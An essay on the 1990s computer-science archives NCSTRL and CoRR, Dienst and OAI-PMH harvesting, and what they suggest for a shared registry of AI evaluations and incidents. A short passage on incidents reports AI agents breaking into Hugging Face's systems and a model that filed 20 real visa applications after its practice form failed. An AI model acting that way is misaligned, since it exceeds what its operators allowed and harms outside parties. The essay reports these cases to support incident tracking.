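# Centralised and federated archives: what CoRR and NCSTRL suggest for a shared registry of AI evaluations and incidents

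## Two archives of computer science and the registry proposed for AI

The Networked Computer Science Technical Reference Library (NCSTRL, pronounced "ancestral") and the Computing Research Repository (CoRR) were online archives of computer science papers that opened in 1995 and 1998 respectively. NCSTRL was a federated archive, in which universities and laboratories kept their documents on their own machines and made them jointly searchable through a shared protocol, a set of rules for how machines send requests to each other. CoRR became part of a centralised archive, where a single organisation stores the documents, sets the rules and runs the search. That archive was the physics server at Los Alamos National Laboratory that is now arXiv. CoRR's founders also connected it to NCSTRL, so it was a hybrid of the two designs from the day it opened.

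The designers of a shared registry for AI face much the same choice. Companies that train AI models and outsiders who test them produce many test results and a growing number of incident reports, but there is no common place to look them up. One body could hold all the records, or each organisation could keep its own and agree on a way to search across them. Computer scientists tried both approaches in the 1990s and recorded the problems they had.

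### Technical reports before NCSTRL

A technical report is a paper that a university department or laboratory issues itself, often well before the work appears in a journal, if it ever does. Before computer networks, these reports travelled by post. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who started arXiv, recalls in *It was twenty years ago today* (2011) that authors mailed photocopies of a new article to only a small number of people, for purely practical reasons, so everyone else had to wait.

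Computer science departments later began putting reports on the Internet with the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which lets a user on one machine copy files from another. Davis (1995), in *Creating a Networked Computer Science Technical Report Library*, described how a reader found papers this way. Somebody who had learned that Cornell ran an FTP server would list its contents, copy a file with a promising name such as "README", read it to see which papers looked interesting, and go back for those. The reader would then repeat the process at the next university.

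Marc VanHeyningen, a doctoral student at Indiana University, put the Unified Computer Science Technical Report Index (UCSTRI) online in May 1993. Its program visited the FTP sites, collected their README and index files and merged them into one searchable list, so the sites didn't have to do anything. VanHeyningen reports in *The Unified Computer Science Technical Report Index* that by 1994 the list covered 9,766 items at 177 sites and had drawn 119,630 queries in just under six months. Entries broke when a department moved its server or renamed a file, for example from "Index" to "Index-1994". VanHeyningen ran the service as a hobby and mostly couldn't give it the eight to ten hours a week that he guessed proper support would take.

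Two other systems that appeared the same year required more of the departments. The Wide Area Technical Report Service (WATERS) required every site to describe its reports in one fixed format and supplied a tool for doing so. This made searches more accurate, but each site had to install and run software. Dienst, which came out of a project sponsored by the US Defense Department's research agency, let readers search by author, title or abstract and treated the different file formats of a paper as one document. VanHeyningen conceded that both were better to use than UCSTRI, but they had only a handful of participating sites in 1994, compared with 177 for UCSTRI, which required nothing of its sites.

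The WATERS and Dienst teams met on 7 and 8 April 1995 to work out why there was still no universal library. According to Davis, they concluded that they had relied too much on word of mouth and that many departments that did know about the systems thought installing one was more trouble than it was worth. Part of the trouble was the risk of choosing the wrong system. WATERS and Dienst were incompatible, so departments seemed to be waiting to see which would prevail.

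NCSTRL came out of the merger, and the teams offered two levels of membership to make joining easier. A "Standard" site ran an extended version of Dienst. A "Lite" site only had to put its reports online and keep a catalogue file up to date, while a central server handled indexing and search. Even the federated archive therefore relied on a central service for members that couldn't or wouldn't run Dienst themselves. By December 1998 more than 100 institutions, mainly universities, had joined. Leiner (1998), in *The NCSTRL Approach to Open Architecture for the Confederated Digital Library*, preferred to call them a confederation, because each stayed autonomous and could choose its own technology as long as its services kept to the agreed interfaces.

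### arXiv, the centralised model

arXiv began smaller than any of these. In August 1991 Ginsparg spent, by the account in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), "a couple of afternoons" at Los Alamos writing software that let a group of physicists share drafts by email through one central repository. Ginsparg expected about a hundred articles a year. The aim was to remove some of the unfairness of the paper system, in which geography and institutional rank decided who saw new work early. Within a few years the repository moved to the web at xxx.lanl.gov (hence "XXX" or "the LANL archive" in papers of the time), and it took the name arXiv in 1999.

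*A Computing Research Repository* (Halpern, 1998) reports that arXiv held over 75,000 papers by November 1998 and was adding about 25,000 a year. It had more than 35,000 users and copies running in 16 countries, and the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation paid for its full-time staff. It did not use peer review. Boboris (2026) announced in September that arXiv is becoming an independent nonprofit, with $17.2 million from three philanthropic organisations to support the change.

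### The committee's three options

Computer scientists had nothing like it. *Annoucing [sic] A Computing Research Repository*, the 1998 announcement of CoRR, described papers scattered over personal pages, departmental pages and "various ad hoc sites known only to cognoscenti". In May 1997 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's large professional society, had formed a committee to consider an online repository. Joseph Halpern of Cornell chaired it. Its 21 members included Carl Lagoze, who had helped to build Dienst, and Edward Fox, who had worked on WATERS, but nobody from Los Alamos. The published accounts of the committee's reasoning therefore come from people who had first-hand knowledge of NCSTRL.

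The committee turned down the obvious option of joining arXiv, which, Halpern wrote, "clearly works and works well", mainly because arXiv was technically closed. It had no interface that other repositories could link to, so outsiders couldn't easily extend it or build services on it.

NCSTRL had that open interface and was already a computer science project. CoRR could have become a node, one of the member servers, by running Dienst. But a Dienst server managed the documents of one institution. Halpern and Lagoze pointed out in *The Computing Research Repository* that it had no provision for anyone to submit papers or for moderators to review them, and a repository for a whole field needs both.

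Building a new system would have given the committee whatever features it wanted, but would have taken more time, money and expertise than it was willing to commit.

More generally, Halpern and Lagoze thought that long-term preservation, conversion to new file formats and dependable service are easier when experienced staff control everything. In NCSTRL, some departments maintained their servers carefully and others paid them little attention, and readers, who saw only the combined result, thought worse of the whole system. But centralised systems typically gave other people's programs no way to connect. Halpern and Lagoze were reluctant to name one correct design, and suggested a middle ground, a federation of repositories that are each well run.

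The committee based CoRR on both arXiv and NCSTRL. Authors would submit papers through arXiv's software, and volunteer moderators would check only that each paper belonged to its subject area, not its quality or novelty. Staff at Los Alamos agreed to make the arXiv server answer a short list of requests in Dienst, NCSTRL's protocol, so that NCSTRL could treat arXiv as another node. Readers could then search for papers through either arXiv or NCSTRL.

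CoRR opened quietly on 15 September 1998. After an initial burst of over 100 submissions, papers came in at slightly more than one a day. Of the roughly 1,200 papers it held that winter, about 900 came from an older arXiv section on computation and language, while NCSTRL gave access to more than 27,000 others. After a year CoRR held about 1,800 papers, and Halpern, in *CoRR*, still thought it too early to tell whether it would catch on. CoRR did catch on and is now the computer science part of arXiv, while NCSTRL has closed. Centralisation may not be the only reason, since arXiv also had a paid staff and physicists had already been using it for seven years.

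### Developers, evaluations, incidents and registries

A developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI is one.

An evaluation is a test of a model, such as running Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An evaluation record is a structured account of one such test, including how the tester ran it. How a test is run can change the score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, which differ because the testers used different software to run the exam.

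An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* treats this as a leading example. People disagree about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts them as incidents. In one borderline case, a model from Anthropic, another developer, was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this case fits new US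 federal guidance, under which an agent breaching its operator's controls can count as an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected.

A registry is a shared system that gives each evaluation or incident an entry, whoever holds the full report. AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows what an entry can look like. Incident 1697 concerns a former Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. The entry has a number and a one-line description, and it points to an account of the case published elsewhere. (*AI Model Registries*, a proposal from 2024, uses the word differently: *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends national registers of the models themselves, with details such as their size and the computing power used in training.)

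### Where the records are now

Evaluation results are scattered. Developers publish theirs on company blogs and in system cards, the documents released with a new model. Outside evaluators use their own sites, research papers and leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported anything, which left readers with no second report to compare.

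Incident reports are harder to trace. Some end up in public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in 2018. Others go to governments, since European and Californian law require developers to report certain serious incidents, and three US agencies opened voluntary reporting channels in October 2026. These routes leave gaps. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the European authorities. GovAI notes that the public heard of the year's recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

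As of late 2026, no single shared registry covers all AI evaluations and incidents. *Every Eval Ever* comes closest for evaluations. It combines a common format with a public collection of contributed results, and by May 2026 it had over 200,000 of them, for 22,235 models. But contributions are voluntary, so the collection lacks tests that developers keep private. For incidents, McGregor had hoped from the start for a federation in which companies and governments would collect and share their own data. In June, McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

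Two newer systems are still only proposals. In August the Linux Foundation asked for comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would report security incidents within four business days, according to Channel Dive. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries pilot a common set of incident categories and a secure way of exchanging reports before any wider framework (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Neither plan includes evaluation results. There is also some disagreement about what a shared system would be for. Slides from a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society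 from formal notices to a government body.

### Three tests, and a difference of motive

Archives and registries can do well or badly in ways that are easy to run together, so it helps to fix some words. A report is *reliable* if it is accurate and complete. It is *persistent* if it stays available and unaltered. It is *discoverable* if a reader who does not know of it can find it. (Halpern and Lagoze used "reliability" partly for whether a server answers, which in these terms belongs to persistence.)

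A report can meet one standard and fail another. A paper on a departmental FTP server in 1992 may have been accurate, but people who had never heard of the server couldn't find it. A confidential incident report in a government inbox may be candid and well preserved, but no outsider will come across it. A system card is easy to find, but readers can't tell from it which tests the developer ran but didn't report.

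The archives of the 1990s worked mostly on persistence and discoverability. They could largely leave reliability to the authors, whose names were on the papers and who wanted colleagues to read them. VanHeyningen remarked that academics had long exchanged their reports freely and did not generally expect to earn money from them. Authors benefited when their papers were easier to find, so Davis could recruit for NCSTRL by promising a wider audience, especially to authors at less well-known institutions.

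This holds only some of the time for developers. A company whose model tops a benchmark will want everyone to see the score. It has less reason to share a poor result on a safety test or an account of how an agent escaped, because competitors, customers and courts can all use such information against it. McGregor observes that a detailed and honest record of what went wrong is just what a plaintiff's lawyer would want. So a developer may gain by withholding a report, sending it late, or wording it to reveal less, and a registry that copied only CoRR's check for relevance would not catch any of this.

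arXiv's current difficulty is of the opposite kind. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and on 1 October it tightened the limit on how many papers each author may submit, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained, partly to give its moderators time to catch up.

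## How Dienst joined separate repositories

The name Dienst referred to a plan for splitting a digital library into separate services, the protocol those services used to communicate, and the software that implemented both. "Dienst" is Dutch for "service". Lagoze explained in *Re: DIENST, some comments* (1994) that this was no coincidence, because Jim Davis, who helped to write Dienst, had married a Dutch woman.

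Dienst requests were ordinary web addresses. Each address named the server, the service, a version number, the request and any details the request needed. Lagoze (2000), in *New Dienst server at Cornell is Santa Fe Compliant*, listed several that worked on Cornell's server. One ended in "List-Contents?file-after=2000-01-01" and was a request for everything filed since the start of 2000. Anyone could type such an address into a browser, though most requests came from other programs.

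### The six services

Halpern and Lagoze divide Dienst into six services, of which the first three work alone and the others draw on them.

Dienst's repository service stored and delivered documents. The same document could exist in several formats, such as PostScript for printing and scanned images for the screen, and a reader could request a single page.

The index service took queries, searched the documents' metadata (structured information such as title, author and date) and returned the identifiers of matching documents. The info service reported the state of a server.

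The collection service joined the repositories into a federation by listing the member organisations, the index servers that covered each one, and the repositories from which each index server should fetch its metadata. It grew out of a simple list of Dienst servers that Cornell kept in 1994 and that other sites checked from time to time.

The registry service stored information about the library's users. (A registry of AI evaluations or incidents is closer to what Dienst called a collection.) Finally, the user interface service produced web pages for readers and turned their clicks into Dienst requests.

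D-Lib Magazine's *The Networked Computer Science Technical Reference Library (NCSTRL)* adds a name service to the list. NCSTRL gave each document a "handle", a persistent identifier that kept working when the document moved. The name service looked up the handle and returned the document's current location.

One index server could cover several repositories, so not every member had to run its own. In *Using Query Mediators for Distributed Searching in Federated Digital Libraries*, Dushay, French and Lagoze counted over 100 repositories but only about 50 index servers in February 1999.

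### From a query to a file

Suppose a reader in 1998 wanted a paper by Hartmanis with "computational complexity" in the title, and entered the author and title on NCSTRL's main page. The user interface server behind that page already had a table of members and index servers. *Defining Collections in Distributed Digital Libraries* (Lagoze and Fielding, 1998) explains that the server fetched a fresh copy of this table from a collection server every hour.

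The interface uses this table to select which index servers to query, and sends each one a SearchBoolean request containing the two conditions. Each index server checks its own metadata and returns the handles of any matches. The interface waits for the replies up to a time limit, which some servers regularly missed, then merges them, removes duplicates and shows the reader one list. This is live search, meaning that several servers handle the query while the reader waits.

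The reader clicks on a title. The interface uses the handle to find the right repository and sends it a Formats request for a list of the paper's available formats. The reader chooses PostScript, the interface sends a Disseminate request for that format, and the repository returns the file. Until this last step, the paper has stayed on its department's machine, and only descriptions of it have moved around the network.

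### Connecting arXiv

arXiv's software could do none of this in early 1998. The short list of requests that its staff agreed to support had five entries. List-Partitions returned the subject areas, such as databases or artificial intelligence. Formats and List-Versions returned the formats and versions available for a given paper, and Disseminate returned the paper itself. List-Contents returned bibliographic records, in the standard format that NCSTRL already used.

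arXiv did not support SearchBoolean, because at the time it could not search for one term in the author field and another in the title field. The designers therefore had an index server elsewhere in NCSTRL periodically download arXiv's records using List-Contents and answer the queries itself. Copying metadata like this is called harvesting. Dienst did not need to be redesigned, because its collection service already recorded separately where a document was stored and where it was indexed. A search for Hartmanis would find a CoRR paper through the other server's index, and clicking the result would fetch the file from Los Alamos.

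Harvesting lasted longer than live search. In 1999 arXiv's founder and others called a meeting in Santa Fe on linking such archives. The protocol that came out of it was a subset of Dienst, according to Warner (2001). That protocol became the Open Archives Initiative's protocol for harvesting metadata. By October 2002 NCSTRL itself was harvesting records from departments.

### Why not translate the web pages?

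NCSTRL could have connected to arXiv without any help from Los Alamos. A translator program on the NCSTRL side would have turned each Dienst request into an ordinary arXiv page request, then extracted the titles and authors from the page that came back. Halpern and Lagoze accept that this would have worked, but they rejected it for two reasons.

One problem was that a program reading arXiv's pages would keep breaking. arXiv's staff designed the pages for people, and even a small improvement to a page's appearance could stop a program written for the old layout from working. Davis pointed out a related weakness in UCSTRI, the 1993 index of departmental FTP sites, which drew its catalogue records from README files written in ordinary prose for people to read. Under a shared protocol, arXiv could redesign its pages freely, provided its answers to the five requests kept the same form.

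They also objected that translators don't scale. If every site needs a separate link to every other site, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of sites. Ten sites need 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and twenty need 190. With a shared protocol, each site needs one implementation, so adding an eleventh site takes one new piece of software instead of ten new links.

This second argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that each site connects directly to all the others. NCSTRL could instead have put a translator that produced Dienst in front of each outside archive, so ten archives would need only ten translators. It already did something similar for some members, using proxy servers that fetched their material over FTP and the web. Most of the saving comes from having a common language, whoever does the translating.

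The objection about breakage still stands, and it is as much about responsibility as about software. Once arXiv's staff had agreed to support the protocol, somebody at Los Alamos had to keep the answers correct. The need for somebody to do this kind of work had put many departments off installing Dienst. At Los Alamos the work was fairly light because the protocol had five requests to support.

### Testing the case for well-managed repositories

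Halpern and Lagoze took a middle course, a federation of well-managed repositories, because they thought centralised archives were better at preservation and dependable service, while federated ones were easier to extend and gave more local control. They wrote only months after CoRR opened, so they couldn't offer it as proof.

Their evidence for dependability was that arXiv had run for seven years and was handling about 70,000 transactions a day. That is good evidence of a working service, but it's a single case, and seven years is too short to show much about preservation. They gave no figures for how often arXiv was unavailable.

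They gave no figures for NCSTRL's neglected servers either, and relied on another paper by the system's own builders, *NCSTRL* (Davis and Lagoze, 2000), which was then unpublished. People who criticise their own system deserve some credence, and there is also an outside account, *Taking Local Resources Global* (Jensen, 1998), which describes the University of California, Berkeley, one of the original members. The computer science department's server was old, and the job of managing the collection "moved unpredictably from one clerk to another". The department had enjoyed the pioneering work but regarded upkeep as routine and outside its research goals.

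Berkeley's library took over in December 1996. Adapting the software took about 30% of a programmer's time for three months, and staff had to edit more than 800 catalogue records, some barely legible. After that, loading a report took three to ten minutes if nothing went wrong. Jensen reports that service became stable. However, Dushay and colleagues found in logs from the following spring that a Berkeley index server replied in time to only 7% of the searches sent from Berkeley's own interface.

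The Berkeley case mostly supports Halpern and Lagoze. Berkeley stayed in the federation throughout, and by the librarian's account the service improved when people whose job was to look after documents took charge of it. But they also relied on the centre, Cornell, which rebuilt the master index several times a week and helped when a report wouldn't load. Jensen noted that the library would have to maintain the software itself if it wanted to build another collection like this one.

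The evidence for the claim about extension is mixed. arXiv had no interface for outside programs until its staff added one for CoRR, and they did so without giving up central storage or control. The earlier lack of an interface seems to have come more from the habits of the period than from centralisation.

*The ERCIM Technical Reference Digital Library* (Andreoni, Baldacci and colleagues, 1999) offers the best evidence on the federated side. It describes how seven European research institutes joined NCSTRL but wanted features it lacked, including subject classification and abstracts in their own languages. They added requests and optional parameters to Dienst that standard NCSTRL servers ignored. NCSTRL's readers could still search the European reports, but they couldn't use the new fields. The institutes also kept their own habits. For example, librarians at the German institute preferred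 to enter documents themselves, so they left the online submission form switched off.

However, Dienst was less extensible than its admirers hoped, because an open protocol can be extended only in ways its design allows. CoRR's September 1998 announcement, published as CRA's *Computing Research Repository for Computer Science* (1998), looked forward to "a global multi-disciplinary research collection". Two months later, Lagoze and Fielding admitted that a Dienst interface had trouble working with more than one collection, which had prevented them from adding physics and mathematics.

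Halpern and Lagoze stated that organisations wanted local control but did not try to measure how many did. They reported that some departments were debating whether to keep their own repositories or send their papers to CoRR and maintain only a list of links. They expected some authors to submit papers to both CoRR and a departmental repository, so that a search would find the same paper twice, and suggested giving all copies a common identifier.

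The middle course is a judgement, and probably a sound one, but it lacks a way to make repositories well managed. NCSTRL's members were autonomous, and nothing in Dienst obliged a department to replace an old server or put a competent person in charge. The later harvesting protocol didn't solve this either. Warner (2003), in *Eprints and the Open Archives Initiative*, surveyed the repositories registered to use it and found 17% unreachable or broken. A federation of managed repositories needs conditions of entry, and somebody with the authority to drop a neglected member or take over its records, as Berkeley's library did.

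### The same design for AI records

A registry for AI could copy the link between CoRR and NCSTRL fairly directly. Each developer, outside evaluator and incident collection would run its own repository, and every repository would answer the same five requests. A central index would harvest the descriptions and handle searches.

| Request | What an AI repository would return |
|---|---|
| List-Partitions | The kinds of record it holds, such as cybersecurity tests, biology tests and incidents |
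| List-Contents | A short description of each record: the model, the test or event, the date and who reported it |
| Formats | The forms in which a record exists, such as a public summary, a full report or raw results |
| List-Versions | Every version of a record, with dates |
| Disseminate | The chosen version in the chosen form, or a notice that access is restricted |

Someone looking for every test of whether a particular model helps with cyberattacks would search the index and might find one entry from the developer and another from an outside evaluator. Each entry would link to a record that its owner still held. A small evaluator without the staff to run a server could post a catalogue file for the central index to collect, as NCSTRL's Lite members did.

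Companies would probably find this easier to accept than a central archive, because they could list a sensitive report without handing it over. NCSTRL is one precedent, since its members set their own access restrictions and a Dienst request returned the restrictions on any document, according to D-Lib (1998). Another is arXiv, which in 2001 let anyone harvest its metadata but required a special arrangement for harvesting the papers.

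The protocol would guarantee that every repository replied in the same form and that a reader could fetch a listed record or learn that it was restricted. Software can test this by sending each request and checking the reply. Members would still have to agree on some things outside the protocol, as Leiner acknowledged for NCSTRL. For example, two evaluators could both answer List-Contents correctly but use different names for the same test, and a search for one name would miss results listed under the other.

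The protocol could not guarantee that the records were complete. List-Contents returns what the owner has put in the repository. If a developer runs forty safety tests and enters thirty, the reply is valid and doesn't show that ten are missing. NCSTRL had the same problem, but it mattered less because departments usually left reports out through carelessness, and the reports' authors would want the mistake fixed. An owner of AI records may prefer to leave some out. Even when a server is often down, outsiders can't easily tell whether the owner is neglecting it or is reluctant to share the records.

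The protocol also could not guarantee that the records were true. In arXiv's early experience with harvesting, its software had to guess which text was an author's name and which was an affiliation, because arXiv had stored them together as loose text. The software also had to recognise, for instance, that the "II" in "Mark Smith II" was not a surname. A wrong guess would still have produced a correctly formatted record. A false test score would also pass a format check, as would an incident report that left out the most important facts.

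Harvesting gives some protection against records that later change or vanish. Because arXiv couldn't run NCSTRL's searches, somebody else's machine held a copy of arXiv's descriptions. If an AI index harvested every day and kept its old copies, it would still have an embarrassing entry after the developer removed it. With live search, no copy would remain unless somebody saved the results.

A federation can also expose a gap in one member's records if another member has recorded the same event. An outside evaluator that tested a model would list the test in its own repository, where the developer could not delete it. This would seldom help at present, because two parties rarely report on the same model and benchmark.

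## How a reader finds a report

A search page may search many servers live, use an index that harvests their metadata, or use the single index of a centralised archive such as arXiv. A reader might not notice which method a page uses until a server is down or sends back something the index can't read.

### The chance of a complete answer

Suppose a live search goes to N servers, and each replies in time with probability p. If the servers fail independently, meaning that a failure at one does not change the chance of a failure at another, the probabilities multiply, and all N servers reply in time with probability p^N.

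| Servers searched | All reply, if each replies 95% of the time | All reply, if each replies 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

With 100 servers that each work 95% of the time, only about six searches in a thousand return a complete list.

On average, 95 of the 100 servers still reply, and a reader looking for a known paper on one server finds it 95% of the time, however many other servers there are. Most readers would therefore find the service better than the low figure suggests. That figure matters to a reader who needs to see everything, such as a student checking whether anybody has already proved a theorem.

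Servers that share a network or a power supply tend to fail together, so a complete answer is more likely than p^N, which assumes that servers fail independently. In the extreme case, all 100 servers run on one machine that works 95% of the time, so 95% of searches are complete and the rest return nothing.

The formula also uses the same p for every server, but if one server replies to 7% of searches, the chance of a complete answer can't exceed 7%, however reliable the others are.

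### How often NCSTRL's servers replied

Dushay and colleagues used the logs of five NCSTRL servers for March and April 1997 to measure the actual ratio of replies that arrived before the time limit to search attempts. Two of the servers were at Cornell, one behind NCSTRL's home page and one in the computer science department. The others were at the University of Virginia, Berkeley and a research institute in Greece. Each server sent searches and kept an index that other servers could search, so the researchers calculated a ratio for each pair.

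| Index searched | From Cornell's department | From NCSTRL's home page | From Virginia | From Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell's department | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| NCSTRL's home page | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Virginia | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Greece | 0.89 | no searches | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Berkeley | no searches | no searches | no searches | 0.07 |

The ratios range from 0.99 down to 0.07, depending on both who was searching and which index they searched. The index on the home page's machine answered 97% of Virginia's searches but only 28% of Berkeley's. Distance explains little of this, since Berkeley nearly always got a reply from Cornell's department, across the country, and hardly ever from its own index.

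Some pairs worked well in only one direction. Virginia got a reply from Cornell's department 99% of the time, while the department got one from Virginia only 53% of the time. The connection between them must have been working, so the fault was probably in Virginia's index.

Two people could type the same query on the same afternoon and get different lists, because the indexes did not always respond. Multiplying down the columns gives a rough estimate of how often they all did. If the failures were independent, a search from Virginia had a 47% chance of getting a response from all four indexes it used, and a search from Berkeley had about a 0.5% chance of getting one from all five.

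The searches were also slow. The servers that sent them spent between 44% and 54% of their time waiting for indexes to reply. Even the fastest index, at Cornell's department, took an average of 1.9 seconds to answer a search sent from the same machine, about nineteen times as long as its log recorded. The log left out some of the work, including receiving the request and sending the reply.

Dushay and colleagues then tried to predict which indexes would reply. Assuming that an index would do the same as last time was right about 90% of the time, and more elaborate formulas hardly improved on this. A search service could therefore skip an index that was likely to fail and try a copy elsewhere. If each of 100 indexes had an independent copy and every machine worked 95% of the time, an index and its copy would both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a complete answer would rise from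 0.6% to 78%. But somebody has to set up and maintain the copies, and skipping an index that has no copy saves time but leaves its records out of the results.

NASA had similar trouble with far fewer servers. Its Technical Report Server, which opened in 1995, searched 20 separate collections, most of them at NASA's own centres. Nelson, Rocker and Harrison explain in *OAI and NASA's Scientific and Technical Information* that a search could finish no faster than its slowest node, and that an unreachable node delayed the whole search until the time limit passed. NASA therefore sent each query to only six of the more popular nodes unless the reader chose others.

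This made searches faster, but readers had to know which of the other 14 nodes might hold what they wanted. Nelson and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to expect this. The nodes also ran different search software, so only simple queries worked on all of them. The service still attracted about 30,000 search sessions a month.

They judged live search feasible below about 20 nodes and difficult above 100. This is a rule of thumb from experience, but it fits the arithmetic fairly well. If each server replies 99% of the time, the chance of a complete answer falls from 82% with 20 servers to 37% with 100. NCSTRL had about 50 index servers, and many of them replied much less than 99% of the time.

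### One index for everything

A centralised archive avoids the multiplication, because N is 1. Nelson and Allen (2002), in *Object Persistence and Availability in Digital Libraries*, ran a script that tried to download 50 documents from each of 20 digital libraries, three times a week for just over a year. arXiv was completely unreachable on one of the 161 test days, so it was up on 99.4% of them. For 100 independent servers to all be up that often, each could fail only about once in 16,000 attempts.

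The comparison slightly favours arXiv, since the script ran early in the morning from a single machine in North Carolina. Whatever the exact figure, a central index has the further advantage that readers can tell when it fails. They get an error message and come back later, whereas a live search with three of its 50 servers down still returns a list of results, which may look normal.

CiteSeer, a search service for computer science papers, found papers by crawling, with a program that visited websites and copied the papers it came across. Authors and departments did not have to do anything. Stribling, Li and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Searching over Many Sites* that this put the whole burden of running the system on one site, and they doubted that it could keep up as the collection grew. A crawler also finds only what is on the open web.

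### NCSTRL changes over

The original NCSTRL, based on Dienst, shut down in October 2001, during Nelson and Allen's test. Their script failed on 36% of its NCSTRL downloads, compared with 1% for arXiv. The NCSTRL figure includes the weeks after the closure, so it overstates how often downloads failed while the service was working. Still, Nelson and Allen thought the erratic responses helped explain why NCSTRL's operators gave up on Dienst.

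*Digital Libraries at NASA* describes the replacement for the original NCSTRL, a harvesting version that Old Dominion University built with Virginia Tech and the University of Virginia. The new version's search engine came from Arc, an earlier service that harvested from several archives.

Some members took longer to change. In May 2002 Garey Mills, who looked after Berkeley's reports, asked a mailing list how other sites had managed. Berkeley had switched to NCSTRL's Lite membership about six months earlier to get away from Dienst, but its scanned reports still needed Dienst to link small page images to full-sized ones. Liu (2002), in *The state of transition from NCSTRL --> OAI*, replied with two programs that let a Dienst server answer harvesting requests.

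Those requests followed the Open Archives Initiative Protocol for Metadata Harvesting (OAI-PMH), which grew out of the Santa Fe meeting. Lagoze and Van de Sompel explain in *The Open Archives Initiative* that the protocol divides the work between data providers, which make their descriptions available, and service providers, which collect these descriptions and build things like search pages. The designers kept the data provider's job simple so that more organisations would join.

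DLF, a federation of research libraries, described a registry that listed nearly 1,050 active repositories by 2006. That was about ten times the number at which Nelson and colleagues thought live search became difficult. According to DCMI's *OAI-PMH*, version 2.0 of the protocol has been stable since 2002.

NASA rebuilt its report server in the same way. Readers of the new version searched everything by default and could use more precise queries. But it started with about 12,000 full documents, compared with 300,000 in the old one, because most of the centres had not yet added the new interface. The programming took a few days per collection at first and later less than a day, but getting every centre to do it took longer.

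### A harvest, step by step

Suppose an index harvests a repository every Monday.

1. The harvester, the program that does the collecting, asks the repository to identify itself. The reply gives the repository's name, its administrator's email address and whether it keeps track of deleted records.
2. The harvester requests every record that the repository has added, changed or deleted since the previous Monday.
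3. If the list is long, the repository sends it in batches. Each batch comes with a resumption token, a short code that the harvester sends back to get the next one, and an empty token marks the end. In an example from Lagoze, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2005), in *Guidelines for Harvester Implementers*, a list of 20 entries arrives in three batches of nine, nine and two. If the connection drops, the harvester sends the last token again. If the token has expired, it has to start the list from the beginning.
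4. Each record has an identifier and the date of its latest change. The harvester adds the new records to the index, replaces old versions and deals with any deletions.
5. The following Monday's request overlaps the previous one by a day, because a record might have changed while the harvest was running or later that day. The index receives some records twice, but it can recognise them by their identifiers.

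The weak point of a harvested index is that it can go on listing a report after its owner has removed it. OAI-PMH lets a repository choose whether to track deletions permanently, temporarily or not at all. Lagoze, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2002) warn in *The Open Archives Initiative Protocol for Metadata Harvesting* that if a repository doesn't track them, deleted records "will simply vanish from responses". Weekly harvests of the changes will then never show that the records are gone. To detect the deletions, the harvester has to copy the whole repository again and compare it with the index.

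### The National Science Digital Library

OAI-PMH was meant to be easy, and the National Science Digital Library tested it thoroughly. The library was an American collection of teaching material funded by the National Science Foundation. It launched in December 2002 and by early 2006 held over a million records, nearly all describing material on other people's servers. Its team had no cataloguing staff and expected to automate almost everything.

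*Metadata aggregation and "automated digital libraries"*, by Lagoze, Krafft and colleagues, reviews three years of metadata harvesting. In the last two of those years, the team attempted more than 2,600 harvests, and 64% succeeded. The monthly failure rate stayed between 25% and 50%, despite two major efforts to reduce it.

Only 23% of the failures were transient, such as a network fault that passed by itself. In most other cases the repository had broken the protocol's rules or sent badly formatted data, and harvesting generally couldn't resume until the repository's staff fixed the problem. Even a repository that had worked for months could break after a software upgrade.

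At a success rate of 64%, a live search of just eight servers would be complete only about 3% of the time. Harvesting works much better at that rate because after a failed harvest the index still has the copy from the last successful one. The reader finds the older records and misses only the recent changes. But the team harvested each collection only every one to three months, so a collection that kept failing could be half a year out of date while its entries looked the same. If the first harvest failed, readers found nothing from that collection.

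Getting a first harvest to work was particularly hard. It took an average of 98 emails between the team and the provider, and for one collection it took two years from first contact. Eight typical providers averaged about 170 archived messages a year each, just over a third of which were routine notices of success.

Lagoze and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of skills. A provider needed expertise in the teaching material, in cataloguing and in running a server, but many collections had only one part-time worker. Some shared the work, and 37 collections used eight servers between them. Other providers, especially commercial publishers, were unwilling to share. In 2004 the National Science Foundation required the collections it funded to share their metadata, which overcame some of the reluctance but didn't provide the missing skills.

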